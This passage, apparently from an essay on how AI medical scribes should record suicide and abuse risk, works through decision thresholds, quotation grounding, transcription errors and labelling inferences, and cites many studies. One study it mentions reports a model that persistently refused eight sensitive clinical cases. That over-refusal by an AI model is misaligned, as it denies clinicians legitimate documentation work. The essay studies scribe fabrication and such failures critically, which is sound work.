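A patient can dispute an invented allergy more easily than invented suicidal thoughts, because clinicians know that many suicidal patients deny being suicidal. If she insists that she never said such a thing, a reader who trusts the note may take that as another denial. A parent whom a note wrongly describes as abusive has the same difficulty.

### The assertion threshold

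Doctors have a method for weighing errors like these against each other. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a doctor should treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. They first described a single treatment threshold in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, and added the option of testing before deciding whether to treat in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

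To apply the method to a scribe, let p be the probability that a person really disclosed a risk. Let C_FP be the cost of stating a risk that the person did not disclose (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of leaving out one that they did (a false negative). If the scribe states the risk, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the risk out, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Stating it is cheaper when

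p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the assertion threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If B is the harm from a miss and H is the harm from a false flag, the two formulas are identical.

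If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag, a scribe that can only state a risk or leave it out should state any risk with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It would then state some risks that are probably not there, and could be wrong up to 20 times for each time it was right. This is the most precise form of the argument for flagging when in doubt. The arithmetic is sound, so any disagreement has to be about how much worse a miss is, or about whether the scribe really has only two choices.

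C_FN has to be the average harm over all missed disclosures. Setting it to the harm of a death would make it too high, because most missed disclosures do not end in one. Appleby and colleagues put the suicide rate among users of English mental health services at 35.5 per 100,000 in 2023, or about one in 2,800. People who disclose suicidal thoughts are surely at much higher risk than that, but the great majority survive. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which an outcome such as a blood clot both defines the disease and measures the harm, so the calculation counts it twice.

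A ratio of 20 would follow if, for instance, a miss raised the chance of death by one in a thousand and a death were as bad as 20,000 false flags. Whether that comparison is reasonable depends on what a false flag leads to. Many people would accept 20,000 brief, unnecessary questions to prevent one death, but far fewer would accept 20,000 unnecessary detentions. So no single ratio can be right for every clinic, and a service that responds gently to flags can accept more false ones.

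The trust effect can also raise the threshold. Suppose one false flag in twenty leads somebody to withhold a real disclosure later. If a false flag otherwise does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20, this doubles the harm of each false flag to 2, and the threshold rises to 2/22, or about 9%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also show that the threshold depends on whose values are used to set it. If a patient minds a false flag five times as much as the clinic assumed, the ratio falls from 20 to 4 and the threshold rises to 20%. With self-harm, both errors harm the same person, so a clinic could at least ask patients what they would prefer. With abuse and threats, asking the people involved would not produce an agreed number, because a miss mostly hurts a child or another potential victim, while a false flag mostly hurts the accused person (and a child whose family is investigated needlessly).

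The legal term "reasonable suspicion" doesn't supply one either. In *Reasonable suspicion*, a 2005 survey, 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania said how likely abuse would have to be before they had reasonable suspicion. Of these, 35% gave a probability between 10% and 35%, and 15% gave at least 75%. We can run the threshold formula backwards to find how a doctor with a given threshold weighs the two errors. A doctor who reports at 10% acts as if missed abuse were nine times as bad as a false report, while one who waits for 75% acts as if a false report were three times as bad as missed abuse.

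Probably few of these doctors believe anything like that. The survey also asked how high abuse would have to rank on a list of possible explanations for an injury, and 85% gave contradictory answers to the two questions. Many required a probability of 50% to 60% but would also have accepted abuse as the fourth or fifth most likely explanation, which is impossible. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) found the same inconsistency in Germany, where doctors have no duty to report. In that survey, 78% wanted a probability of at least 50%, compared with 69% in the American data, but only about 9% of the German doctors contacted responded. A developer who told a scribe to flag anything that meets "reasonable suspicion" would be leaving the threshold to whatever the model had learned from people who disagree about it.

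### Asking first

A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease can often order a test. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper therefore sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Instead of ordering a test, a scribe can ask a human, for instance by showing the clinician the passage before sign-off and asking, "Did she mean this?"

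Suppose that asking costs c and always settles the matter. Asking then beats leaving the risk out when c < p × C_FN, and it beats stating the risk when c < (1 − p) × C_FP. So asking is best when p lies between

c / C_FN and 1 − c / C_FP.

If a false flag counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 20 and a question as 0.2, asking has the lowest average loss when the probability of a real risk is between 1% and 80%. At 10%, for example, the average loss is 2 for leaving the risk out, 0.9 for stating it and 0.2 for asking.

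The harm from a miss affects only the lower limit. If the two errors are equally harmful, with C_FP and C_FN both equal to 1, asking is best between 20% and 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses this result, which is known as Chow's rule. Making a miss 20 times worse moves the lower limit from 20% to 1% and leaves the upper limit at 80%. The danger of missing a suicidal patient is therefore a strong reason to ask about faint hints, but it doesn't justify stating a risk on weaker evidence while somebody is available to answer.

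Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, uses the general version of these formulas for robots that must carry out an instruction, question it or refuse it. He sets the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction at 20, refusing a clear one at 4 and asking an unneeded question at 1. He describes these values as a preference, not an estimate, and the same applies to the costs in the scribe example. He also assigns a cost of 2 to asking about an unsafe instruction, since a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out anyway. Questions to a clinician have a similar weakness, because a tired clinician may click "no" in order to go home.

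The answer may also be wrong because patients can deny suicidal thoughts that they have. A clinician who was in the room, or who can replay the recording, can usually say whether the patient spoke of suicide. It is harder to establish whether the patient has suicidal thoughts, since Obegi's review suggests that about half of those who do will deny it. Let p now be the probability that the thoughts exist, and suppose that a false denial leads everyone to drop the matter. Asking then costs 0.2 plus half the cost of a miss for each real case, and it is the best choice only when p is between 2% and about 7%. Above that, keeping the concern on record whatever the patient answers has a lower expected cost. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, the formulas for both thresholds likewise include the test's accuracy.

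The flagging view is right that a patient's "no" should not always remove a concern from the record. That justifies noting that the clinician remained worried, but not attributing to the patient something she did not say.

Each question also does more harm as questions become more frequent. In a psychiatric clinic, a scribe that asked about every possible risk with a probability above 1% might ask about most patients. If that raised the harm of a question from 0.2 to 0.5, asking would be the best choice only between 2.5% and 50%. In this example, asking remains the least harmful choice at some probabilities as long as a question does less than about 95% as much harm as a false flag.

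### How many flags would be true

The share of flags that are true depends heavily on the base rate, even if the scribe does not change. The numbers in this example are all invented. A scribe writes 10,000 notes, recording 95% of real disclosures and putting a false flag in 0.5% of the other notes. The last three rows use the earlier costs of 20 for a miss, 1 for a false flag and 0.2 for a question.

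| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real disclosures | 200 | 10 |
| Disclosures recorded | 190 | 9.5 |
| Disclosures missed | 10 | 0.5 |
| False flags | 49 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are true | 79% | 16% |
| Total cost if the scribe never flags | 4,000 | 200 |
| Total cost if it states every flag as fact | 249 | 60 |
| Total cost if it asks about every flag | 248 | 22 |

The base rate of disclosed suicidal thoughts might be 2% in a clinic where they come up fairly often and 0.1% in one where they almost never do. Both clinics get nearly the same number of false flags, but real disclosures are so rare in the second that five out of six flags there are false.

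The second column shows that a high proportion of false flags is not enough to refute the case for flagging. Even when 84% of the flags are false, stating them all does less than a third as much harm as never flagging, because the share that are correct, 16%, is well above the threshold of 4.8%. With these harms and error rates, flagging stops being worthwhile only when fewer than about one conversation in 3,800 contains a disclosure.

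The conclusion depends on the ratio of 20. If a miss is only five times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 16.7%, and flagging in the second clinic becomes slightly worse than never flagging. The totals also leave out how professionals respond to false flags. If they find that five flags in six are false, they will tend to stop reading them carefully, and then they will dismiss some of the real ones. The summarizer would still record 95% of disclosures, as in the example, but fewer of them would lead anyone to act.

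The last two rows show that whether the scribe asks or states matters more at a base rate of 0.1% than at 2%. At 2%, the two options do almost the same harm, because 79% of the flags are true and stating does less harm only above 80%. At 0.1%, asking does about a third as much harm as stating.

### Stating a risk or asking about it

Organizations that flag readily tend to have a person review the flag before any serious consequence follows. At OpenAI, a small team of trained people reviews each case before the company contacts a parent. OpenAI then tells the parents that their child may have mentioned self-harm, without giving the exact words, according to the security company Bitdefender. At the VA, a positive screen leads to an evaluation.

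NICE distinguishes between "considering" and "suspecting" maltreatment. To consider maltreatment means that it is one possible explanation, for example when an animal has bitten a child who wasn't properly supervised. The professional should then look for other signs and do at least one of three things: talk to a more experienced colleague, gather information from other agencies, or arrange a review. "Suspect" applies to stronger evidence, such as a hand-shaped bruise, and leads to a referral. In either case, NICE says the professional should record exactly what they observed and heard, from whom and when, and why they are concerned. *Child Maltreatment and Intimate Partner Violence in Mental Health Settings* recommends the same two levels to mental health professionals, and adds that they should be aware of their own stereotypes when they consider maltreatment.

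The case for recording possible risks does not justify recording them as established. A false flag can be checked, but only if the reader knows it needs checking. A reader who sees "Possible suicidal thoughts, clinician did not ask" can tell that someone still needs to ask the patient, but may take "Patient reports suicidal thoughts" to mean that someone already has.

In the invented appointment, the patient said that some mornings she did not see the point of getting up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she has suicidal thoughts. That is far above the 4.8% threshold, so under the flagging view the scribe should draw attention to the remark, which seems right. But she did not report suicidal thoughts, so "Patient reports suicidal thoughts" would be false however likely it is that she has them. The scribe can give the next reader the full warning by recording her remark and noting that nobody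 asked her about suicidal thoughts.

The remaining argument for the blunter sentence is that readers may skip over anything marked "possible". A busy doctor will probably react faster to a plain statement. If nobody can reach the clinician or the patient before a decision is due, the two-way threshold applies again, and a low probability can justify acting. Even then, an urgent message to a person on duty would get attention without leaving a false sentence in the file. The extra attention is also likely to fade, because once doctors learn that most of the plain statements in their clinic are false, they will treat those as merely possible too.

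### False denials

Anyone who worries mainly about missed risks should worry just as much about false denials. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a Swedish study published in 2025, examined the records of people who later died by suicide. Specialists in physical medicine had documented suicidality in only 24% of them during their last two years. Roughly a third had seen a doctor in such a service in their last month, and most of those had no suicide risk assessment in their records. An accurate scribe would have left the subject out of those notes or recorded that nobody asked. A scribe that wrote "denies suicidal ideation" would have recorded an assessment that never happened, and researchers would not have been able to tell that it was missing.

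A false denial in the note can do as much damage as an omitted disclosure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the next clinician asks about suicide 100% of the time when the note contains a disclosure, 60% when it doesn't mention suicide, and 20% when it contains a denial. Omitting a real disclosure lowers the chance that the clinician asks from 100% to 60%. Recording a denial when nobody asked the patient lowers it from 60% to 20%, also a drop of 40 percentage points. If the patient disclosed and the scribe wrote that she denied it, the drop is 80 points.

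Even when a patient really did deny having suicidal thoughts, the denial should reassure a reader less than it usually does. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have suicidal thoughts and half of those 100 deny it, then 950 patients give a denial, including 50 who have the thoughts. A real denial therefore lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%, still slightly above the 4.8% threshold. A denial invented by the summarizer provides no information about the patient, so the probability stays at 10% while the reader believes it has fallen.

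Because missing a risk does much more harm than raising a false alarm, a scribe should flag possible risks but be cautious about recording possible denials. If it leaves out a real denial, somebody may have to ask again, which counts as a harm of 0.2. Suppose an invented denial does as much harm as a missed risk when the patient is at risk. The harm is then 20 for one patient in ten, or 2 on average. On these figures, the scribe should write "denies suicidal ideation" only if it is more than about 91% sure that the clinician asked and the patient said no. The same reasoning applies to "denies thoughts of harming others" and "no safeguarding concerns", which a scribe can invent just as easily when nobody has raised the subject.

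## The case for requiring the speaker's own words

If a scribe should write "denies suicidal ideation" only when its confidence is above about 91%, it needs a sound way to estimate that confidence. One answer is verbatim grounding, which allows a claim in a summary only with the exact source words that support it. To record a denial, the scribe would have to quote both the clinician's question about suicide and the patient's "no". If nobody asked, the scribe has no question to quote and can't write the denial.

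Developers have implemented parts of this requirement. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a scribe for telehealth clinicians whose prompt allows only treatment plans that are "explicitly and verbatim stated" in the transcript. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025), the prompt asks a model to mark which indicators appear in an interview and to give one to three verbatim quotations for each. A model can fail to follow either prompt. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) enforced the rule with ordinary code, which discards any quotation that is not an exact substring of the transcript and empties any high-stakes field that has no quotation left.

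Enforcement matters because models misquote. *EVis+* (2026) reports an audit of 1,338 passages that a research tool for geoscientists presented as quotations from the literature. Only 24.1% matched a source exactly, while 41.9% were nearly right and 26.8% were paraphrases. Many newer models do much better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer clinical questions using verbatim quotations from medical guidelines. Ten quoted accurately at least 97% of the time, and the least accurate model did so 66% of the time.

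### How the method works

For risk statements, the full method would have five steps:

1. Select passages. A model searches the transcript for anything that might concern self-harm, abuse or threats. It takes whole sentences and the turns on either side, so that "tried to kill himself" keeps its subject. It should select generously, because the later steps only remove things.
2. Write the claims. The model sees the selected passages and nothing else, and it writes one fact at a time from them.
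3. Match the quotation. Ordinary code looks for the quoted words in the transcript, character by character.
4. Check the meaning. A second model, or a person, checks who said the words and about whom, whether a "not" changes them, what time they refer to, and whether they support the whole claim.
5. Link to the audio. The note stores the moment at which the words occur, so that a reader can play them.

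Code can also copy the speaker's words. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) had a model point to numbered sentences in patients' records. If a scribe did the same with a transcript, code could paste in the chosen sentence, so the model could not misquote it.

Otherwise someone has to decide how exact a match must be. Zhang and colleagues ignore differences in capitals and minor symbols, which is harmless, but they also accept an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. That is dangerous for risk statements, because "I … want to die" would pass as a quotation of "I don't want to die". Repairing inexact quotations is also risky. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, replace an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the source, using a cut-off of 0.7 for word overlap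 (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both). "I would hurt him" and "I would never hurt him" share four of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.8. The program would therefore change the first to the second and leave it beside a claim that the speaker had made a threat. So a repaired quotation has to go through the fourth step again.

When a check fails, Jiang and colleagues delete the claim. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, which makes a scribe, describes a system that can correct an unsupported claim, delete it, or dismiss the alarm as false. Deletion alone is too crude for risk statements because it can remove a real disclosure that was only misquoted. It would be better for the scribe to try again from the same passage and, if the claim still fails, print the passage without the claim. If the words are not in the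 transcript at all, the scribe should drop them and tell the clinician. It should also note in any empty field that it found no supporting statement, because a reader may take a blank under "suicide risk" to mean that there is no risk.

The rule also conflicts with content filters, since a child's own description of abuse may contain the wording that BastionGPT tells its users to avoid. Arvan and colleagues found that their model persistently refused eight cases, all with sensitive clinical content. Having code copy the sentence would help only if the filter let the model read the transcript.

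### The invented appointment

The patient in the invented appointment said, "Some mornings I don't see the point of getting up. My brother tried to kill himself last year." Suppose a model proposes the claims below, each with the best quotation it can offer.

| Proposed claim | Words offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient reports a plan to end her life. | "I have a plan" | No match, because nobody said this |
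| Patient denies suicidal ideation. | None | No question and no answer to quote |
| Patient attempted suicide last year. | "tried to kill himself last year" | Matches, but the words are about her brother |
| Patient's brother is currently suicidal. | "My brother tried to kill himself last year" | Matches, but the words are about last year |
| Patient reports low energy in the mornings. | "Some mornings I don't see the point of getting up" | Matches, but she did not mention energy |
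| Patient reports suicidal thoughts. | "I don't see the point of getting up" | Matches, but she did not say this |
| Patient says that some mornings she does not see the point of getting up. | "Some mornings I don't see the point of getting up" | Passes |

Exact matching stops only two of the six false claims, and stopping the other four depends on the check of meaning. If that check fails, the quotation still helps, because a clinician who sees "low energy" next to the patient's own words can notice the difference without replaying the session.

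The rule is hard to apply to the sentence "Clinician did not ask about suicidal thoughts," even when it is true. No single passage shows that something didn't happen, so the program has to check the whole transcript for such a question. Models may be bad at this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes, calls AI checkers' weakness in this area "omission blindness". A quotation check also can't find a disclosure that the first step missed, because it examines only what is in the note.

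### Quoting first or citing afterwards

Researchers use the term "attributed generation" for producing text that points to its evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts methods by whether the system looks for evidence before, during or after writing. An AI scribe could select passages from the transcript and write the note from them, or write the note first and then search the transcript for support.

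The measurements do not clearly favour quoting first. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared systems that cite while they write with systems that add citations to a finished draft. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the sources it should have. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and included 74% of the sources. Across all the datasets, human assessors found invented citations in 41% of the responses that cited while writing and 37% of those that cited afterwards. Nearly all the systems used Llama-3.1-8B, a small, now old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current products, but the trade-off between correctness and coverage may well persist.

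Yeginbergen and colleagues also tested small models. When simply told to quote, one model scored 12.8 out of 100 for finding the right passages on a set of general questions. Forcing it to copy from the source raised the score to 55.1, and repairing its quotations afterwards raised it to 61.9. But on biomedical questions, the same repair lowered another model's score from 28.8 to 20.9. The models also cited early material most often, with 81.8% of citations on the biomedical questions going to the first two of five documents. If models do the same with long transcripts, they will cite too few of the disclosures that come late in a session.

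The best evidence for adding citations after writing the answer comes from research on patient records. Arvan and colleagues' system scored 62.9 when choosing the sentences needed to answer a question and 79.8 when matching a finished answer to its evidence. Even for the first task, they had the model draft answers before choosing sentences, because it is easier to judge what an answer relies on than to judge relevance without one. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025) also found that prompting for the answer first worked better than the alternatives.

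But clinicians wrote the finished answers in the matching task, and those answers were presumably correct. A scribe's draft may be false, and a search for text to support a false claim will return the closest match. For "Patient attempted suicide last year", the search returns the sentence about her brother. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an automated checker may accept two sentences on the same topic as a match even if their dates differ. It also notes that selecting passages first can lose a qualifier, so quoting first isn't safe by itself either.

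For risk statements, it is probably better for the model to quote the speaker before writing the summary, then search the source again afterwards. Quoting first keeps the model from writing a claim and then looking for a quote to justify it. The second search can check for a missing qualifier or a later remark that changes the meaning.

### Real words beside false claims

Zhang and colleagues found that checking whether a quotation matches the source is not enough, because an accurate quotation may not support the claim attached to it. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figure for full support was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for the best model. When a quotation did not fully support a claim, it usually supported part of it. For example, one model wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin,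 starting from 12 weeks of pregnancy, and the quotation supported the aspirin but not the date.

Most of these claims did have support in the guidelines. When the researchers searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, they found enough evidence to raise its share of supported claims to 85.1%. A scribe that deleted every claim without full support would delete many true ones unless it searched again. Transcripts of therapy sessions could well be harder than guidelines, because they are less tidy and a patient may spread one disclosure over ten minutes.

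When a quotation supports only part of a risk statement, the gap is hard to notice. Suppose a note says, "Patient has thought about suicide since her divorce and keeps pills for the purpose", and quotes her as saying, "I've thought about ending it since the divorce." The quotation doesn't mention pills, but it makes the whole sentence look proven. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that readers often equate citations with credible proof. A quotation that nobody has checked against its claim could therefore be worse than no quotation, which is a good reason to allow only one fact per claim.

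A speaker can also correct what they just said. Fox and colleagues describe a clinician who proposed a thumb splint called a spica and immediately said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe recorded "Thumb spica applied". A quotation of just "thumb spica" would match the transcript, even though the clinician had retracted it. If a patient says she took an overdose in March and then explains that she meant her sister, the same mistake would put a false history of self-harm in her record.

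### Words that nobody spoke

Even a perfect check against the transcript fails if the transcript is wrong. Jiang and colleagues took 272 simulated consultations, added background noise to the recordings, and compared the results with those from the clean versions. With the loudest background speech, false safety-critical flags that the clean version lacked appeared in about 92% of the consultations. Adding their quotation filter, and having the same model audit its own draft, brought this down to about 84%. With loud but steady noise, it fell from about 66% to 52%. The share of outputs rated unsafe fell further, from about 92% to 71% with background speech, so the check was worth having. (The original prompt had already asked for verbatim evidence, so these figures show what enforcement added to asking.)

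One likely reason for the modest effect is that the noise had put false words into the transcript. In one example, a patient described an aching ankle, and the speech recognizer added a question about blood in the stool and the sentence "I take Metformin". In another, it dropped "don't" from a patient's statement that they did not see a rash. A quotation of either false sentence would match the transcript exactly.

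Software can't yet reliably catch such inventions. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people check business-call transcripts from seven modern speech recognizers for invented words. All seven invented words, sometimes in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct. The researchers chose difficult clips, so their rates don't apply to ordinary recordings. The best detector they tried on one Whisper model found only 58.5% of the transcripts with inventions, and nearly half of its alerts were false.

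A second recognizer could help catch invented statements. The seven systems tended to invent the same short phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay", so their agreement on those is weak evidence that anyone said them. Two systems are much less likely to invent the same sentence about an overdose. But requiring both transcripts to match would also reject some real statements. Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AegisVox*, transcribed 390 recordings again and found that 97.0% of the clinical facts in the first transcripts also appeared in the new ones. When two transcripts disagree about a risk statement, someone who was in the room should decide which is right, or someone should listen to the recording.

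### Disclosures without explicit words

The main objection to requiring the speaker's own words is that people often disclose suicidal thoughts or abuse without naming them. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,635 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. Trained annotators found no explicit mention of suicide in 37.4% of them, and no phrase that supported the risk rating in 36.0%. Some of those writers may not have been suicidal, but they had chosen to post in a forum about suicide. A patient who came about her back pain would probably be less direct. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI therapist, instructs its AI judge to count suicidal thoughts expressed "indirectly or circumspectly".

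Inference is also a normal part of writing a medical note. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that evaluators who treat anything unspoken as a fabrication misunderstand the job. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells medical documentation software. They sort claims into five tiers, and the third column of the table below adds an invented example of a risk statement for each tier.

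| Tier | Their medical example | A comparable risk statement | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" becomes "headache" | "I think about killing myself" becomes "thinks about killing herself" | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase or equivalent name | "Pain after every meal" becomes "post-prandial pain" | "I think about killing myself" becomes "suicidal ideation" | Supported |
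| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use become "likely" peptic ulcer disease | "I don't see the point of getting up" becomes "likely suicidal ideation" | Supported |
| 4. Overreach | No family history becomes a family history of diabetes | Poor sleep becomes a suicide plan | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | A denial of alcohol use becomes an alcohol-related problem | "I've never hurt myself" becomes a history of self-harm | Hallucinated |

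The researchers generated notes from 100 anonymized transcripts and had an LLM judge (a language model that checks another model's output) assess them twice. The first time, it flagged any claim nobody had explicitly stated, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second time, it accepted reasonable inferences and could look up medical terms and drug names in a knowledge base. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The researchers warn that penalizing inference could push developers towards notes that are faithful to the transcript but incomplete and possibly dangerous.

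This is good evidence that a literal standard rejects a lot of ordinary medical writing. A rule that refused "lisinopril" because the patient had used a brand name would be useless. These results are weaker evidence that the second standard is right. Similar averages don't show that the judge and the humans flagged the same claims, and the company was assessing notes of a kind it sells. The paper doesn't name psychiatry among its specialties. Fox and colleagues compare these results with their own and hold that neither a strict nor a lenient standard is the true one.

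The paper's sample note also shows how inference can introduce invented details. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years but never says how much. The note gives him a "15 pack-year history", which would mean a pack a day.

### Whether risk statements need a stricter rule

Someone who accepts all this can still object that inference is acceptable for ulcers but not for suicide. The two cases differ in their consequences, but also in the strength of the inference. Abridge calls an inference reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would feel confident making it from the transcript alone. Its example is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring blood sugar. If other readings are also plausible, Abridge calls the inference questionable. The patient who doesn't see the point of getting up may be suicidal,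 depressed without being suicidal, or tired of her job. Under Abridge's ordinary definitions, "Patient reports suicidal thoughts" would therefore already be questionable at best.

Some risk inferences are much stronger. If a patient says, "I've written the letters and found a home for the dog", almost any clinician would worry about suicide, and it seems perverse to forbid the scribe from naming that worry. But a reader of that sentence hardly needs the label. A label would add the most when the patient's words are vague, which is also when it is most likely to be wrong. Labels do have a practical use in searches, since a service that searches its notes for "suicidal" would miss this patient's statement. A separate alert to the clinician could solve that without attributing a conclusion to the patient.

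The best reason for a stricter rule is that a checker can accept standard phrases that nobody said. Vachhani and colleagues accept "Alert, in no acute distress" as a normal summary for a patient with normal vital signs, although nobody in the sample transcript says the phrase or mentions vital signs. That is probably harmless for a man with stomach pain who is chatting with his doctor. But "denies suicidal ideation" is just as standard in psychiatry, and a checker that accepts customary normal findings could accept that too, even if the patient never said it.

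A stricter rule still faces three difficulties, the first of which is knowing when to apply it. In the psychiatric notes that GPT-3.5 rewrote, the sentence about paracetamol looked like a routine line about medication, but the patient had been using the drug to harm herself. A tool that required quotations only for sentences it recognized as risk statements would have allowed the rewritten line without one. It would be safer to apply the rule to every claim that draws on a source passage about risk.

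Abuse can also show up as a pattern. A woman may mention that her husband checks her phone, keeps her bank card and dislikes her sister's visits. No single remark supports the label "controlling behaviour", but the three together might. The rule can let several quotations support one claim, as some attributed-generation systems do, and the reader can then judge whether they support the claim together.

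Some evidence, such as a bruise, a long silence or a child's fear of a parent, leaves nothing to quote, so the professional has to add it.

Checking claims against the patient's existing record would not solve these problems. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares hospital discharge summaries with the rest of the record. It grades explicit support above indirect support, such as long-term metformin use for a claim of diabetes, and flags claims that have no support or contradict the record. In tests with deliberately inserted errors, it caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its alerts for them were correct. But if clinicians had copied a false history of self-harm from note to note, the checker would grade it as explicitly supported. The evidence for a risk statement has to be what the person said, with the date and the speaker.

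So the stricter rule should govern what a scribe attributes to a patient, but not which remarks it keeps. The scribe can quote indirect remarks in the note and leave the inference to the clinician. This works only if the scribe finds those remarks in the first place. Feng and colleagues' best model scored 0.787 out of 1 for picking out the phrases that annotators had chosen, after training on posts from that same forum. A scribe listening to a routine appointment would have fewer clues about what to look for.

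### The cost of keeping the words

Exact words also expose people more than a summary does. The invented patient's quotation reveals her brother's suicide attempt, and he never agreed to be in her file. A parent or partner who can log in to a patient's account could read exactly what she said about them, which may be dangerous if that person is abusing her. Clinicians can already restrict access to sensitive entries in some systems, and these restrictions would matter much more if a scribe quoted disclosures.

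Recordings are even harder to protect. Singh and colleagues point out that removing a name from the transcript leaves it in the audio, along with the speaker's voice. They tried replacing voices and names with artificial ones. After voice conversion alone, an automated check found 77.9% of the clinical facts intact, compared with 97.0% in the original audio, though they caution that some of the loss may come from the speech recognizer and the AI judge. Some original names also survived. A disguised recording would be poor evidence in a dispute over whether a patient said "never".

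Alma and Upheal delete their data after sign-off. Deleting the audio protects privacy, but it also means nobody can check the transcript that the quotation comes from. A service could instead keep the few seconds around each quoted risk statement and delete the rest of the session. That would help a patient who says the note misquotes her, but not one who disclosed abuse and finds no mention of it in the note.

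## The case for marking uncertainty and source

A scribe that can only quote leaves the reader to work out what a remark implies. On a less strict view, it could include an inference about risk, provided the note labels it as an inference and gives its source. Readers can then see the possible risk and distinguish the inference from what the patient said.

Roth and Ayers make the best case for marking uncertainty and source. They argue that a scribe does three jobs when it drafts a psychiatric note, and that the evidence for each is different. The examples below illustrate these jobs using the invented appointment.

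| Job | What the scribe has to go on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative: organizing what the patient reported | The transcript | "Some mornings she does not see the point of getting up." |
| Observation: describing the patient's mental state | Sometimes the transcript, sometimes nothing | "Mood low, eye contact good." |
| Reasoning: diagnosis and plan | The transcript and a little of the patient's history | "Probable depression, low risk of suicide." |

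A reader could check the remark about mornings against the recording. The recording couldn't support the other two lines, because a microphone can't pick up eye contact and the doctor never assessed her risk of suicide. Yet all three lines would look equally authoritative in the finished note.

Better sensors would solve only part of this problem. A camera could record eye contact, but the scribe's description would still be a machine's guess in a section that has always recorded what a clinician saw. Roth and Ayers add that richer data may make such guesses more plausible and therefore harder to question. They want developers to give every field a provenance label showing what the scribe transcribed, what it inferred, and from what. If the recording can't support a mental status field, they want developers to leave it blank or flag it for the clinician.

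Roth and Ayers offer this as their own clinical reasoning, not as validated guidance, and acknowledge that nobody has measured how these distinctions affect accuracy or safety. Patients seem to care about the distinctions. In an evaluation Roth and Ayers cite, 63% of 103 patients were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, but only 30% with AI supporting a diagnosis.

The idea also fits how doctors already write. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, argues that medical notes separate what a doctor observed, inferred and verified, and that an unverified statement is not necessarily false. If nobody followed up the patient's remark about mornings, her risk is unverified, and leaving the remark out of the note treats that risk as if it did not exist.

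Labeling the inferences in a note could also ease the dispute in *Beyond Literal Summarization* over whether inference counts as fabrication. Readers who think it does could ignore the labeled inferences, while others could still use them.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies that train the underlying models have written rules about uncertainty, but these are very general. An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours (*On OpenAI's Model Spec*). In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec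 Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is care, which includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar overall to the old. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, likewise says that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

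A scribe could follow these principles by writing "possible suicidal thoughts", by quoting the remark without comment, or by asking the doctor about it, so its developer still has to choose. The developer also can't assume that the model follows the principles. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

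### Forms a mark can take

| Mark | In the invented appointment |
|---|---|
| Source label | "Said by patient: 'Some mornings I don't see the point of getting up.' Inferred by scribe from this remark: possible suicidal thoughts." |
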